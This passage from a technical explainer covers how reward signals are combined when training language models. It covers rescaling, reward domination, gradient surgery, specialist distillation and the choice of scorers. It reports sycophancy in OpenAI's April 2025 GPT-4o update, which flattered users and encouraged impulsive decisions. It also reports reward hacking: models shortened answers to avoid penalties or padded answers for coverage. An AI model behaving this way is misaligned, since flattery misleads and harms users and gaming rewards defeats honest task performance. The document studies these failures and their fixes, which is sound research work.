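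The formula does not help when a developer adds two rewards for the same response. Suppose a summary gets 1 point for keeping to three sentences, plus a reward model's score, which runs from 2 to 8. A summary that keeps to the limit and scores 5 gets a total of 6. One that breaks the limit and scores 7 gets 7, so it has the higher total. If the developer first rescales the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, the totals become 1.5 and 0.83, and the first summary has the higher total.

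Yu and colleagues rescale the scores for each criterion within the group. Three versions of a text might score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 for accuracy, so close together that their ranking would depend on other criteria. With a pass mark of 0.5, the method spreads these scores to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all three scored below 0.5, it would keep them between 0 and 0.5 so that the best of them could not get a score of 1.

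They also stop minor qualities from making up for serious failures. The reward drops to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Because of the rescaling, a response with the lowest score in its group on two essential criteria can lose its whole reward even if both original scores were above 0.9.

### When one reward dominates

A policy may improve on one reward by giving up something that the other rewards barely measure. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a small model trained only to avoid unsupported statements. Within a few steps its answers became much shorter, because writing fewer sentences is the safest way to avoid unsupported ones. The researchers gave a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge. In runs with another small model, the facts-only reward improved accuracy fastest, but the answers covered no more of what the prompt needed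 than before training. Mixed rewards improved accuracy more slowly but preserved coverage better.

Rewarding coverage can cause the opposite problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training against rubrics raised a model's coverage of research questions from 51.8 to 62.9. A language model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the new answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet at most 1% of the new answers it preferred passed a check for redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers in the same pairs. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not rate the extra material as worth the length.

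*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The redundant answers look like a gap in the rubric, which a more accurate judge would not fix.

Moonshot limits answer length by alternating between two training phases, rather than by adding a brevity score to the correctness score. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward at any length. In the other, an answer that exceeds a length budget earns nothing if the policy already solves that problem often enough. For example, if the threshold were half of all attempts, long answers would lose their reward on a problem the policy solves in six attempts out of eight, but keep it on a problem it solves in only two. Moonshot sets the budget from the lengths of earlier correct answers. The method shortened output by 25% to 30% with almost no effect on performance.

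### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The update, whose rollout finished on April 25, 2025, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to sell their house to pay for a doubtful business. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the user-feedback reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the user-feedback reward has enough weight, the flattering reply gets the higher combined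 score.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on user feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The primary scorer is the same in every row and still scores the candid reply higher, but in the last row its weight is no longer large enough to decide the result. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded replies that users were likely to mark with a heart.

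Besides adding a reward based on user feedback, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. The post gives no results from training without the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

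Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the update because of the positive user results, and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, choices between replies and how much people used the model. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a trial that counts thumbs-ups will make a flattering model look better, so the trial had the same weakness as the new reward.

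OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block launches over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and let some volunteers try certain updates early. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, still thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, according to comments collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

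### When one domain undoes another

Training a policy on one kind of task can weaken its other skills, as the CARE-RL experiments showed. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, using two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Mathematics answers received a reward of 1 if they matched the known answer, and a general-purpose Skywork reward model scored the chat replies.

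The team first trained on one domain and then the other. When Qwen learned mathematics first, its later chat score was 9.6 points below that of a model trained only on chat, but when it learned chat first, its mathematics score was just 1.3 points below that of a mathematics-only model. The researchers think this is because mathematics training makes a policy's output less varied, which leaves it fewer kinds of reply to learn from later, while chat training makes the output more varied. However, when chat came first, the mathematics stage erased much of what the model had learned about chat.

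Mixing the two domains in every batch did not solve the problem. Even when 90% of the prompts were mathematical, Qwen did worse at mathematics than a model trained only on that domain.

Gradient surgery, a technique from 2020, changes how training combines the two domains. A gradient is a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the weights. In a network with only two weights, the best change might be (4, 0) for mathematics and (−1, 1) for chat. Two changes conflict if multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products gives a negative total. Here the total is −4, so they conflict. Adding the two changes gives (3, 1), which helps mathematics but makes chat worse, because its total with the chat change is −2.

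Surgery removes the conflicting part of each change:

new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the changes for the two domains, g₁ · g₂ is the total just described, and |g₂|² is the sum of the squares of g₂'s numbers. The mathematics change becomes (2, 2) and the chat change becomes (0, 1). Their sum, (2, 3), improves both domains.

The older method treats the whole network as one list, so a conflict in one part can alter the changes everywhere. Modular Gradient Surgery checks each module separately, such as a single attention layer, and applies the formula only to those with a conflict. The table shows the results after training on mathematics and chat. The overall score is the average of 11 benchmarks, including some for following instructions and general knowledge. Chat scores can be negative.

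| Method | Llama: maths | Llama: chat | Llama: overall | Qwen: maths | Qwen: chat | Qwen: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| Chat, then maths | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Simple mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Surgery on the whole model | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Surgery on each module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

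The modular method beat simple mixing by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Most of that gain came from gradient surgery itself, since applying it to the whole model scored only 0.1 and 0.7 points lower. Working module by module helped more when Cai and colleagues added a third domain, instruction following. Llama then scored 27.3 with simple mixing, 30.3 with whole-model surgery and 32.6 with the modular version. Rescaling the advantages separately for each task helped less, raising Qwen's overall score from 40.4 to 41.9, so differences in scale explain only part of the interference.

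DeepSeek avoids combining the rewards at all. It trains separate specialists, each with the rewards for its own domain, and then merges them into one model by on-policy distillation, as Su and colleagues did for judges. The final model minimises this loss:

loss = w₁ · KL(model, specialist 1) + w₂ · KL(model, specialist 2) + …

Each KL term is the divergence between the model and one specialist, and each w is a weight that DeepSeek sets. In *DeepSeek-V4*, this step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of the previous version and used more than ten specialists.

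Moonshot has since adopted a similar design. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and distilled them into one model.

Distillation suits a large developer that can afford to train many specialist models. It also lets each team choose and test its own rewards without affecting the other teams. Gradient surgery is much cheaper because it needs only one model, but Cai and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

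### Specialised scorers against general ones

In the best direct comparison from 2026, *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model to judge whether writing meets its instructions. They generated the training pairs without human judges. In each pair, one response answered a full request, including requirements such as a word limit or a closing question, and the other answered a version with some requirements removed, so it would usually follow the original request less well.

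They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to write, using different rewards, and measured the results on two writing benchmarks.

| Reward | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.0 | 21.51 |
| General Skywork reward model | 61.2 | 23.53 |
| General language model as a judge (7 billion parameters) | 62.1 | 24.70 |
| Specialised writing reward model | 64.4 | 26.05 |

The specialised model was clearly the best of the three, although the general rewards also helped. In a separate test, scorers ranked five responses to the same request by how many requirements each had been given. The specialised model got the whole order right 78.0% of the time, the Skywork model 45.3% and human annotators 79.4%. This test favours the specialised model because the researchers built the test in the same way as that model's training data.

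Two other results weaken the case for specialising. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger general model with no special training, got the order right 78.7% of the time. Another specialised writing scorer did so 42.7% of the time, slightly worse than the Skywork model. A scorer's training data and size therefore matter at least as much as the subject it specialises in. Ren and colleagues trained their model to recognise instructions that a writer had missed, so it may not help much in telling a moving story from a dull one.

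A specialized model can also write the criteria while a general model does the scoring. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for research reports. Its rubrics worked better as a source of rewards than general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model wrote criteria that other models used to revise their writing. One of those models' revised texts scored 0.864 with these criteria, compared with 0.838 with human-curated criteria and 0.849 with criteria from the much larger Kimi K2. The small model's criteria did not do better on every measure, and the experiment tested revision rather than training.

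The evidence for health answers is less direct. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model with automatically written rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, which scores medical answers against criteria from physicians. The model scored 4.5% higher than one trained with rubrics from the best rival method. This shows that better rubrics help with health questions, but because both methods can produce rubrics for any subject, it is not evidence that a dedicated health scorer would beat a general one.

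### Choosing a scorer

The right choice depends mainly on how much of a good answer a program can check, and on how stable the standard is.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | A verifiable reward, with a learned judge only for qualities the check ignores |
| One task, a stable standard and plenty of recent comparisons | A narrow scorer |
| Varied requests, or a standard that often changes | A general scorer with criteria written for each prompt |
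| Some requirements are checkable and others are not | Both, with failures on essential requirements limiting the total |
| A bad answer could cause serious harm | A general scorer plus a separate safety score that the other scores cannot outweigh |

Before training a narrow scorer, a developer should test a strong general model with a good rubric on the same examples. If the two are equally accurate, the narrow model is still worth having when the run needs millions of scores, because it is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Otherwise, using the general model avoids having to collect new comparisons whenever the policy or the standard changes.

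When adding a reward to a run that already works, a developer should train one version with it and one without, and have people compare the results. They should also test for the fault the new reward is most likely to encourage, such as flattery for a reward based on users' ratings or padding for one based on coverage. The test should not rely on the same ratings or rubrics as the reward.
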